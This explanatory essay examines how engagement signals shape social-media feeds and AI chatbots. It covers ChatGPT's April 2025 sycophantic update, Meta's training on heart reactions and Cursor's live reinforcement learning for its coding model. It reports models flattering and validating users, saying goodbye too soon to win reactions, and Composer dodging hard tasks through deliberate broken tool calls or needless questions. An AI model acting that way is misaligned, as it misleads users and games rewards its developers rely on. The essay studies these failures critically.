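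The results depend heavily on what the model assumes about the order of events. In a simpler version, a click lowered the estimated probability that the user valued a notification from its starting point of 50% to 32%. People often click on a notification to see what it is before asking for fewer of them. Once the researchers included this in the model, a click raised the probability instead. They preferred this version partly because its results matched their expectations, for example that a like should indicate more value than a click. They didn't check the estimates against survey answers.

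The 93% figure for replies is hard to reconcile with Epstein and colleagues' finding that replies barely reflect people's values. Notifications may attract friendlier replies than the main feed does. But someone who angrily corrects a stranger may not want to stop such notifications, and the anchor would then miss the problem. The method can therefore learn only the kind of value that its anchor captures.

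### Changing people's feeds for weeks

Researchers can study how a feed affects people over time by randomly assigning them to different feeds. Ratings of individual posts can't show these effects.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, found that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. In their Facebook feeds, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. But their political polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change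 significantly.

Some of the time people saved went to other sites that also rank for engagement. Iyer reports that users with a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Less time on Facebook or Instagram therefore didn't necessarily mean more time for things people cared about.

Two related experiments on Facebook also found no detectable change in attitudes. One removed reshared posts, which reduced daily use by about 5%. The other, which measured eight attitudes, reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

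These results are evidence against the claim that engagement ranking quickly makes people more polarised. They provide little evidence about whether the ranking serves its users, because a feed can waste people's time without changing their politics.

The usual algorithm also changed during the chronological-feed experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. If this drop had applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown only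 about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (1 − 0.591/0.76).

The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election, or larger, if a surge of election misinformation hid part of the improvement. Bagchi and colleagues add that, according to some Facebook employees, the company later dropped the emergency changes to protect its growth. If so, Facebook gave up a feed with better information for the sake of its metrics.

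An experiment on X may explain why switching off an algorithm changes so little. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed in summer 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, but didn't affect polarisation. Among people who had previously used the algorithm, switching it off didn't significantly change their engagement or views.

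Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't unfollow those accounts. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

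The extra engagement brought no detectable gain in wellbeing. The estimate was a decline of 0.03 standard deviations, and given the margin of error, an improvement of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. But life satisfaction depends mostly on other things, so even a feed that people really liked might not change it much.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithm but added software that used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days in summer 2024, the software moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. Participants felt less negative about the opposing party when they saw fewer such posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

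This may be consistent with the Facebook results. The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but also increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only hostile content, so they could measure its effect more directly.

### Are survey answers a better guide than behaviour?

Economists usually trust what people choose (their revealed preferences) more than what they say they want (their stated preferences). A survey answer doesn't commit the respondent to anything, may not predict behaviour, and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. By this reasoning, people who used Facebook less without the algorithm showed that they preferred having it. David Lazer, who worked on the 2020 studies, similarly told Fortune (2023) that the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined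 to do".

But people sometimes regret what they are inclined to do, like the impulsive users in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Milli and colleagues point out that comparing the algorithm's feed with a chronological one can't show by itself whether users want what the algorithm picks. Users might want angrier tweets than a chronological feed provides and have no way to ask for them, so the researchers asked them about each tweet. If the algorithm had only been giving users what they would have chosen, its political tweets should have scored at least as well as the newest ones, but they scored worse.

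This result is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but it doesn't prove that stated preference better reflects what people value. People who tell a researcher they want fewer angry tweets may be describing who they would like to be. The question was also about future tweets, and people can be wrong about what they will enjoy.

People's considered answers aren't always less biased than their impulsive reactions. Milli and colleagues discuss earlier research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. The Twitter audit found the opposite for politics, with ranking by stated preference showing people more posts from their own side. People may deliberately prefer their own political side, so a survey would preserve that preference.

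Behaviour needs as much interpretation. Milli, Belli and Hardt note that people sometimes "like" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so a like isn't a sure sign of value. They suggest judging any measure of value partly by its consequences. If a platform starts ranking by the measure and more users complain or leave, the measure is probably wrong. The same test can apply to survey answers and to clicks.

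Survey answers work reasonably well, on the limited evidence available. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a 2024 workshop that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings and that doing so can improve retention. People may therefore also return to a feed they say they like. Surveys are especially useful when the harm from a bad feed is slow to appear, because an annoyed user can give a low rating today but may take months to leave. However, the workshop's conclusion rests on the platforms' own experience and doesn't show how often using survey answers this way fails.

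Piccardi and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the conflict between what people value and what they engage with can be small. Users in the Twitter audit often said they didn't want to see hostile posts, and moving such posts down in the experiment didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. But the experiment lasted ten days, which is too short to show whether people would visit as often over a year.

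Even a company that trusts surveys more than clicks has far fewer survey answers to learn from, so predicted ratings like YouTube's are harder to get right than predictions of engagement. This is why engagement still has the most influence on rankings, even at platforms that ask users what they want.

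## Does the same thing happen when the product is a language model?

Yes, and users' reactions can change a language model more deeply than they change a feed. A feed's algorithm chooses among posts people have already written, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers, so training it on users' reactions changes the content itself. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, have each described a model that learned to earn good reactions, or avoid bad ones, in ways its engineers did not want.

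### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

In spring 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also included changes involving the chatbot's memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

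OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gives each reward signal, but an invented example shows how a moderate change in them could reverse what the model learns. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 less than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 more on user ratings. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total and ratings make up 20%, flattery lowers the total by 0.14. At 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.02, and training starts to favour it.

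*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose which version of a ChatGPT update to release. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, and a version that staff called HH was the clear winner because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

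These results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Return visits were a more independent measure, but flattery could raise those too.

Before a launch, OpenAI's staff also talk to the new model to check that it behaves as it should, which they call a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ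 on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI put users' positive reactions ahead of its testers' doubts.

Avoiding sycophancy was one of OpenAI's guidelines for its models, but none of the offline evaluations it used to approve launches measured it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on 25 April. Users quickly complained about unearned flattery. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, including answers that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

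That version, released in late March, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because earlier ones were worse at maths, science and coding. An A/B test compares a new model only with the current one, so it can miss sycophancy that increases slightly with each update.

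OpenAI promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

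With the new evaluations, OpenAI could measure sycophancy directly. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own targeted tests, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025.

### Do people prefer a flattering chatbot?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people reward agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in two randomised experiments with 1,604 people.

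In the first experiment, participants read about a dispute in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, then saw an AI answer that either sided with the user or agreed with the majority. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Written dispute | Own conflict |
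|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that the user was right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A team choosing between the two versions by ratings or expected return visits would have launched the one that made people less willing to apologise. A later version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), extends the work to three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

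But more flattery doesn't necessarily bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and measured how often its answers were correct after repeated pushback. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions and rated it on a five-point scale.

| Instructions | Accuracy after pushback | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
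|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Extremely sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

Satisfaction with the last three versions did not differ significantly. A team may therefore gain little by making an ordinary model more flattering, since the version without special instructions already agreed with users most of the time. But ratings wouldn't stop a team from making the model too flattering, because people were about as satisfied with a version that abandoned nearly all its correct answers as with the ordinary one. They also exchanged a similar number of messages with each version, so conversation length would not have revealed the difference.

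The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate differences. It also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. The instructions affected the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, and people may have disliked the way the accurate version expressed disagreement. If so, a more tactful version might get good ratings and still be as accurate.

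OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic version consistently found their conversations more helpful. They also felt better understood from the start, and their lead over the neutral group grew over the three weeks, so a longer A/B test would have made the sycophantic version look better.

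By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Chatbot companies don't usually measure this. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. A count of choices, like a count of thumbs-up, doesn't record people's reasons, which differed by version. Those who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often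 said that it gave the most objective advice.

Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a model on people's preferences. It traces sycophancy to the preferences themselves, not to errors in the reward model that learns them. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Under those conditions, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

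exp(Δ/β),

where Δ is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model.

Suppose people prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time. A standard reward model then scores it higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that flattered in 20% of its answers before training would flatter in 65% afterward. Collecting more ratings wouldn't prevent this, because this reward model already predicts people's choices perfectly. Real training is less exact, and other reward signals can push the other way, as OpenAI says its primary signal did.

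### Side-by-side choices and daily users

Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o before the thumbs-up signal. Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, 2025) that OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT displayed such pairs millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

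The method greatly increased the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. Someone who worked on the model told the Journal that the increase was not only statistically significant "but like a 'wow' bump". Yet early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. They did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two models, though LM Arena has its own weaknesses.

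An increase that large is unlikely to be mostly luck, although the Journal gives no figure. It is harder to tell why people came back. Flattery is one possible reason. Another possibility is that GPT-4o improved at everyday tasks the internal tests didn't cover, since a test of scientific reasoning doesn't show whether a model has become better at drafting an email. Neither daily use nor the science scores can distinguish between these explanations.

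Some employees warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. According to Schechner and colleagues, engineers kept using these signals in later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users. Managers displayed GPT-4o's contribution to daily use on internal dashboards and celebrated it at staff meetings.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI's move to track usage closely in early 2023 was controversial because researchers were used to taking pride in impressive demonstrations and asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become important measures of success.

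One proposal at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to argue that people should use a product less. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months, until OpenAI learned how severely some users had been affected. Some colleagues legitimately objected that the study was small and not rigorous enough. Its results also can't show whether heavy use harmed people or unhappy people used ChatGPT more.

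The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how much chatbots contribute to such crises.

GPT-5 was less agreeable, and many users complained that it was cold. Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Some users were deeply attached to it, but they were a small group. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o daily when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model, though most users no longer had access to it.

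In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should be at the top of leaderboards such as LM Arena. About seven months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update partly because of such signals.

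OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warmer without becoming too agreeable. It also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. Another spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Zuckerberg also assumed in court that people return to Instagram because it is useful. The experiments on sycophancy show why this assumption can be wrong. In those on personal disputes, people were more willing to return to the version that took their side, even though it made them less willing to repair the relationship.

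Both newspapers relied partly on anonymous employees, and neither reported that anyone's pay or promotion depended on daily users. Their evidence about goals is stronger because it includes internal memos. A 5% goal gives teams a reason to favour changes that bring people back, but its effect depends on what else managers measure. OpenAI also missed a more ambitious target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

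### Meta's heart reactions

OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Meta ran a cleaner comparison, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained three versions of its chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded the heart emoji users can add to an answer.

The researchers first checked whether hearts were a good proxy for long-term use. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of answers on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A share 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of returning. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. This correlation comes from comparing users, and it may not hold when comparing changes to the chatbot.

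Only about one answer in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

They then combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3. During training, each version wrote four answers to each prompt, and the software used the best-scoring one to update it. The researchers then assigned live users at random to the three versions.

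| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness and safety both got worse, though Han and colleagues consider them largely maintained. The helpfulness scores have no natural unit, but the model that produces them was trained on raters' choices between pairs of answers, so a difference in score corresponds to a predicted chance that raters prefer one answer to the other. If the 0.25-point drop at the highest weight applied equally to every prompt, raters would prefer the original version's answers about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, the figure would be about 52%.

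The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye too soon, even though Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model gave high scores to farewells. The chatbot ended conversations unnecessarily with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

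These farewells probably account for little of the 28% gain. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which the researchers considered the most visible change. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

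The cheerful tone is harder to judge than the farewells, because someone who wants company may be better off with a warmer chatbot. But the reward model scored factual and false answers almost the same, so it provided little incentive for accuracy. It also tended to give refusals low scores even when refusing was right, because people rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

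The estimated gains are less certain than the published margins of error suggest. Each version answered about a million prompts, and the researchers treated every prompt as independent, although one user may give many hearts. If this clustering raised the variance by more than about 17%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be significant. The 28% gain in hearts is probably real, because it would remain significant unless the variance was about nine times as large.

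Han and colleagues compared several weights for the hearts reward to limit its side effects, and judged 0.1 a reasonable balance. They suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, so that a farewell would be rewarded only where it made sense, but they had not tested this. They list training on retention as future work, so their results don't show whether the additional hearts brought anyone back.

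### Cursor's live training

People who use a coding assistant can check its work more easily than people who ask for personal advice, because they can run the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Engineers collect billions of tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) from live use and convert people's responses into rewards. They then adjust the model, test it offline for serious regressions, and release it. The cycle takes about five hours.

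Coding models usually learn in simulated environments, where the computer that runs the code is easy to simulate but the person who gives instructions and reacts to the results is hard to simulate. Training with real users avoids that difficulty. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error, so the precision of these gains is unclear.

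Two faults in the reward led Composer to avoid difficult work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Engineers discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so those examples carried no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

To see why, suppose a successful task earns +1, a failed one −1, and a discarded one effectively 0. If the model has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call scores better, at 0. With a 70% chance of success, an honest attempt earns +0.4 on average and beats a broken call. The fault therefore affects just the tasks where users most need help. Cursor's engineers fixed it by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt would never score worse.

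The second fault was more subtle. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason to stop asking and write the code. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. The engineers saw this in their monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

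Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, since any step between a user's action and the final score can contain a mistake. But they argue that it is harder to fool real users than to cheat on a benchmark. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want to finish their work and will react when it fails, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

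That last condition is the difficulty, because in both cases users were getting less help and the reward didn't record it. Engineers discovered the excess questions because they also tracked how often Composer edited code. Users may have been annoyed, but this didn't lead to a correction until somebody noticed the pattern and rewrote the reward.

The argument is more convincing where users can see a failure. A programmer will usually notice code that doesn't run, but a security flaw can stay hidden for months, and in the meantime the edit that introduced it counts as a success because nobody has removed it. ChatGPT's users were real too, and many of them approved of flattery. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel seldom learns how it would have gone with different advice.

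Frequent updates also leave little time for slow problems to appear. At one update every five hours, a fault that takes a month to become visible could persist through more than 140 updates before anyone traced it to the change that caused it.

### How the companies noticed

In every case, the company learned of the problem from something other than the signal it was rewarding.

| Company | Signal | What the signal missed | What revealed it |
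|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Flattery and harmful validation | Testers' doubts, then public complaints |
| Meta | Heart reactions | Less helpful answers and early farewells | Separate scores, word counts and reading the answers |
| Cursor | Reactions to code edits | Tasks avoided through broken calls or questions | For the questions, a fall in the editing rate |

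Meta's and Cursor's problems were easy to count once somebody looked. An analyst can search for the word "bye" or plot the share of responses that include an edit. OpenAI's problem, flattery, is harder to detect because a single supportive answer may be reasonable and the fault appears only across many conversations. OpenAI needed either a dedicated test, which it lacked, or enough trust in its testers to delay a launch that the metrics supported.

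More accurate A/B tests would have made little difference, because users probably did prefer HH, and the version of Meta's chatbot with the highest weight almost certainly received more hearts.

The three companies also chose which failures to describe, and each described one with visible symptoms. A model that became slightly less accurate and slightly more pleasant with every update would produce no repeated farewells, no sudden fall in edits and perhaps no public complaints, and its metrics would keep rising. Published cases therefore probably make companies seem to notice such failures more often than they do.

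## Would direct measures of model quality be safer?

A company could instead judge its teams by offline evaluations, such as expert ratings or benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers). A model can't raise its score on a mathematics test by flattering users or saying goodbye. But offline scores can also be high by luck, and the tasks in a test can differ from those the product is meant to do.

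### Do offline gains reach users?

A well-known argument for live metrics comes from the travel site Booking.com. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) draws lessons from about 150 of the site's customer-facing models. For many pairs of models, the paper compares the difference in offline performance with the difference in business results, and the two were only weakly related. A team rewarded for offline gains could therefore have been credited for many changes that did little for the business.

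Daily Dose of DS, a data-science site, summarises two of the explanations. Value saturation means that earlier models have already captured most of the available gain, so more accuracy adds little. Segment saturation means that the old and new models treat most customers alike, so few customers see a difference they could react to. Suppose a new chatbot model gives 95% of users much the same answers and raises the return rate among the other 5% by 10 percentage points. The overall rate rises by half a percentage point, which the earlier test with 10,000 users per group would detect only about one time in nine.

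Noise in live tests would also weaken the correlation between offline scores and live results. In the chatbot example, real differences between changes account for 34% of the variation in test results, so even an offline score that predicted the true effects perfectly would correlate with those results at just under 0.6 (the square root of 0.34).

The offline scores may still have measured accuracy correctly. A weak correlation could result from saturation, from noise, or from measuring something customers don't care about, and the correlation alone can't show which. Even saturation would be a problem for a company deciding what to reward, because the company would be paying for improvements that customers don't notice.

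Airbnb has published mixed evidence on whether models that score better offline also increase bookings. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) charts the gains from a series of search models. The offline score measured how high each model ranked the home that a guest went on to book, and gains in this score came with gains in bookings. However, the first neural network to go live left bookings unchanged. The charts also cover only models that Airbnb launched. Companies tend to launch models that did well in live tests, so the two measures probably agree better in such charts than across all the models a team tries.

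*High Precision Audience Expansion via Extreme Classification in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (2026) describes a newer Airbnb model that chooses which areas of the map to search for homes. On about 10 million past searches that led to bookings, its precision was 11.01% higher than the old model's, and its recall (the share of booked homes it would have found) was 0.04% lower. In the live test, the number of people who made a booking and didn't cancel it rose by 0.17%. Precision and bookings measure different things, and nobody could have calculated the increase in bookings from the increase in precision. Airbnb's engineers tested only one of their candidate models live, partly because such models are expensive to run, so the result can't show whether offline scores had ranked the candidates correctly.

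The correlation of 0.95 at Meta is much stronger, but the offline score there came from a model trained to predict the same heart reactions that the live test counted. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict. Their result also shows agreement with a live metric rather than with quality.

These cases show why companies want live tests. An offline evaluation can show that a model has improved at a task, but not whether the improvement matters to users. There are too few cases here to establish how often offline and online results agree.

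### How a coding benchmark wore out

Benchmarks can become targets too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. A model is given a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and writes a change to the code. It solves the problem if its change passes hidden tests. After OpenAI released the set in August 2024, developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched new models.

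OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for no longer reporting scores on this benchmark. One is that many tests reject correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In one problem, the tests pass only if the new code contains a function with a particular name, which the description never mentions. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

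The other reason is that models' training data included some of the answers, because the projects and their bug fixes are public. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the exact wording for some problems. Google's model reproduced one fix when given only the problem's ID.

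These faults reinforce each other. A test that requires a name missing from the problem description fails a model that works from the description but passes one that remembers the original fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, equivalent to 6.2 percentage points on the full set. In the previous six months, the best score had risen 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. An increase of that size was therefore no longer good evidence of better programming, although memory may not have produced it.

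The audit also suggests that little room for honest progress remained. About 82 of the 138 audited problems were faulty, which is 16% of the full set. If those can't be passed without having seen the answers, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%.

These faults remained even though OpenAI had three experts independently review each of the 1,699 candidates from which it chose the 500 problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

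OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher classed 27.4% of them as broken, and a separate review by software engineers classed 34.1% that way. By the lower figure, 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the top score came from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if, for example, the tests check so little that they accept an incomplete fix.

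A lab can benefit from flaws in a benchmark without cheating. Its engineers may train on public code for good reasons, and that code may include answers to the benchmark. A team credited for its benchmark scores then has little reason to look for leaked answers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A leaderboard that gets new questions every day should be harder to memorise. On Chatbot Arena, which became LMArena in 2025 and simply Arena in 2026, visitors type any prompt they like and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site converts the votes into scores with a method that also works for ranking chess players. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of D points should win a share of votes equal to

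1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points to about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employs many of the researchers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097.

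LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the identical copies' scores are within the margin of error. This is true, but a company can exploit random differences by choosing the highest score, so the winner's curse applies to votes as it does to return visits. With margins of about 21 points on each side, the standard error is about 11 points. Keeping the better of two identical copies would then add about 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 would add about 21.

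More votes make the inflation smaller. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. It also points out that part of such a gain is real if some versions are better at winning votes. Private testing then helps the company find those versions, which the note considers part of a benchmark's job.

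This is the same distinction as the one between the two gaps. A lucky score overstates how many votes a model will go on to win, and fresh votes gradually correct it. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after its release. If the site keeps counting the earlier votes, a model with 2,000 old votes would still have half of the inflation after 2,000 new ones.

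A version that wins more votes in a fresh round of voting isn't necessarily a better model. According to The Decoder, the operators said that if private testing helps companies "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable where people can recognise a better answer, but less convincing for personal advice, because people in the experiments preferred a chatbot that took their side.

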